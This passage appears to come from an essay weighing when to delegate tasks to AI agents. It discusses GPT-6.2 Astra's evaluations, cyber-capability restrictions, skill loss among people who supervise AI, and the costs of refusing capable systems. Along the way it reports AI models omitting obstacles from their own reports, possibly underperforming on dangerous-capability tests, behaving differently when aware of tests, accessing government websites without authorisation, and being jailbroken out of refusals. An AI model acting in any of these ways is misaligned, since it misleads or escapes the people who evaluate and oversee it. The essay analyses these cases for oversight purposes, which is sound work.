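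OpenAI may have required new models to behave roughly as well as GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.1 failed to do and GPT-6.2 mostly did. This fits both decisions, but it is a guess, because neither Jain's statement nor the passages Zvi quotes include a pass mark. The omitted obstacles count against this guess, since poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. Zvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring and containment, so the system as a whole may be safer even if the model is not.

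*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI's new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Despite these gains, a company that relies on the agent's own account of what went wrong should check how often the new model leaves something out before switching to it.

### Skills that are dangerous in themselves

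An agent that always follows instructions can still be dangerous if the wrong person instructs it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, therefore sets capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

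A high score on this kind of test limits what most users may do with the model. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. Because of the rating, OpenAI also isolated its models more strictly, monitored their full sessions and required a model to pass alignment tests before its own staff could use it. It restarted one large training run only after new safety and security requirements were in place.

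The delegation threshold doesn't account for this danger, because L is the user's own loss when her agent fails. If a criminal's agent breaks into a hospital, the task has succeeded and the harm falls on other people, so a higher success rate makes the outcome worse.

These restrictions may not last long. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* says that GPT-6.2 went on open sale with cyber capabilities comparable to those that OpenAI had limited to vetted security teams two weeks earlier. But according to the passages Zvi quotes, only a separately approved group would get a version with fewer refusals. Both accounts could be true if the public model has much the same skill but normally refuses to use it. In that case, the protection depends on how reliably the model refuses. OpenAI found that its new models were less resistant than earlier ones to jailbreaks, which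 are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, and adjusted the refusals in response.

Restrictions also hinder defenders. A bank's security staff could use the same skill to find and repair flaws in its systems. If they can't get access while attackers have an equivalent tool, the restriction makes the bank less safe. Vetting users is a reasonable compromise, though a small bank may wait a long time for approval.

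When high scores lead to restrictions, a developer has less reason to look hard for a dangerous skill, and a model might underperform on purpose. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if GPT-6 Astra did this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed little progress in biological threat capabilities, but an outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Zvi suspects deliberate underperformance, though the evaluators may have tested different things. In either case, a low score is much weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill than a high score is that it has one.

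### Losing the skill to check

A person can also become worse at supervising an agent. Suppose an agent is right on 90% of trips and the traveller catches 80% of its mistakes, so 98% of trips go well. If she gets out of practice and catches only 40%, then 94% go well. For a trip where failure costs 2,000, the delegation threshold is 96%, so she should no longer delegate it even though the agent hasn't changed.

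Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, offers a way to include such effects in the decision. He argues that an arrangement between people and AI should be judged partly by the skills and habits it leaves behind, because a designer can reassign a task in a day but can't restore a lost skill that quickly. In his framework, replacing a current arrangement with a new one is worthwhile if

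Δ + γL′ > κ,

where Δ is the immediate gain in performance, L′ is the change in the value of everything that comes later, γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the future less weight than the present, and κ is the cost of switching. (Heydari writes L for the second term, which here already stands for the cost of a failure.) A handover with a large Δ can still be a mistake if L′ is negative enough.

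A series of sensible decisions to delegate can make the traveller dependent on her agent. Say she gets 97% of trips right herself, and the agent gets 95% right after checking. An ordinary trip costs 112 on average if she books it and 40 if she delegates it, so she delegates. The contract trip costs 340 if she books it and 420 if she delegates it, so she books it herself. After a year without booking ordinary trips, she gets only 90% of trips right. The contract trip would now cost 900 if she booked it, so she delegates that too. Each decision was the cheaper option when she made it, but the contract trip now costs her 420 instead of 340.

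Dependence may be worthwhile. Few people regret that they can no longer do long division quickly, and she saves 72 on each ordinary trip, so she is better off than before if she takes at least two of them for every contract trip. But if the supplier withdraws the agent or a bad update ruins it, she has to pay 900 until she relearns the job. Occasionally booking an ordinary trip by hand might be good insurance, though it costs an extra 72 each time.

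Heydari cites a 2025 field experiment by Bastani and colleagues that measured how practising mathematics with GPT-4 affected school students' skill. Students with an ordinary chat interface did 48% better in practice than students without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided this harm. The students were still learning, so the experiment shows that AI can hinder people in learning a skill, but it did not test whether experts lose skills they already have.

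The evidence on experts is more limited. Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The fall is worrying, but the study had no control group, and the patients or workload might also have changed.

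An organisation can easily overlook a decline in performance if it only compares people who use AI with people who don't. In Heydari's example, performance with AI falls from 90 to 85 while unaided human performance falls from 80 to 70. The apparent benefit of AI rises from 10 to 15, even though the work has got worse. A manager who plotted only the difference might take the increase as a reason to delegate more to AI.

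Heydari also simulated a company with too few human reviewers for a process of several specialised stages. In the simulation, reviewing improved both the people and the AI. The company produced more when it assigned reviewers according to how everyone's abilities had developed than when it followed the best schedule fixed in advance, and a simple priority rule kept nearly all of the gain. Nobody has shown that a real company would gain as much, but the result suggests that managers should sometimes assign reviews to provide practice as well as to catch mistakes.

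### Tasks people want to keep

Some people don't want to hand over a task however well a machine does it. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. The survey ran from April to July 2026 and collected 2,601 answers. Each person considered nine of its 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task an AI system should do if it could do the task completely.

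Respondents to a survey by Wheeler and colleagues were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than tasks involving mental health, physical health or professional work. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money. They wanted less if they worried that it would make their lives less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. These findings are correlations. Only about 58 people considered each task, so the survey can't reliably rank individual tasks.

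Wheeler and colleagues also asked everyone who wanted at least some automation how the AI should do the task. Respondents asked for help or advice in about 66% of the usable answers and asked the AI to carry out the task or produce the result in 48%, with some answers counted as both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which AI does much of the work and a person stays involved. The high demand for assistance supports this, but respondents explicitly kept review or the final decision for a person in only 8.8% of the answers, so the survey is weaker evidence that people insist on control.

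Enjoying a task affects the delegation threshold by lowering H, the cost of doing the task oneself. Suppose the traveller likes planning her holidays so much that H falls from 100 to 10. Instructing and checking an agent costs 20, so even a perfect agent would leave her worse off. Greater capability can't change that, though faster checking might.

Respondents were free to keep a task for any reason, but an employer or a hospital also has to consider everyone else affected. A doctor who enjoys reading scans has a weak claim to keep doing it if patients would be safer with software. A patient who wants to hear a diagnosis from a person has a much stronger claim, because the conversation is part of the care.

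Accountability can be another reason to refuse. When OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government websites without authorisation, the company had to answer for it, and it later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner. A more reliable agent would cause fewer such incidents, but somebody would still have to explain the rest and compensate for them. A firm should decide who that would be before it delegates the work, and naming an employee who signs off on work she can't check isn't enough.

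### What refusing costs

Refusing to use a machine that does better than people can lead to avoidable deaths and waste time and money, and these harms are easy to miss. For example, a patient whose tumour went unnoticed will rarely find out that software might have caught it.

MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that Heydari discusses, is a good example. In one group, AI helped decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and helped them find cancers. In the other, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The AI-supported group needed 44.3% fewer readings and found a similar number of cancers in the first analysis. In later results, it missed a smaller share of cancers without raising more false alarms. A service that screens 100,000 women a year with two readings each could save nearly 90,000 readings, so refusing to change would take a lot of radiologists'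 time away from other patients.

Radiologists remained involved in MASAI, so it doesn't show that software should read mammograms alone. It also doesn't show how years of using the software will affect radiologists' skill. But a hospital could adopt the system, have radiologists read some scans without it, and track how well they do, so a possible loss of skill is a poor reason to give up a measured benefit now.

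Driverless cars pose the same problem with more at stake. If the IIHS crash rates held, human drivers would have about 120 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars every 100 million miles. A regulator who waits for certainty accepts those extra crashes to avoid the ones an unproven system might cause. That can be the right choice for a new kind of road, but the regulator has to justify it as much as they would an approval.

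### Which refusals could measurement lift?

Measurement helps most when somebody refuses a machine because she doesn't know how often it does something. In the earlier example, the traveller could tolerate the agent making an unauthorised purchase on up to 0.9% of ordinary trips. About 330 trips without one would give her the usual 95% confidence that the rate is below that. This works only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does in ordinary use, which is why GPT-6.2 Astra's apparent awareness of tests matters.

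Measuring a dangerous skill more accurately may only confirm that the restriction is right. It would be more useful to measure how often the safeguards fail when determined people try to get around them. If outside testers could show that the safeguards almost never fail, a developer could reasonably open the model to more users.

A hospital worried that doctors who use AI will lose skill can test them without it every few months and compare them with colleagues who never use it. If the two groups do equally well after several years, the worry no longer justifies refusing to use AI. If the AI users decline, the hospital will know how much unaided practice to require.

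A family might refuse to let software write a eulogy because they assume the result would be clumsy. Measurements can correct that belief if it is mistaken. But if the family would rather write the eulogy themselves, they have no reason to change their minds when models improve. People might also refuse a system because of concerns about responsibility, since test scores can't settle who should answer for a failed operation.
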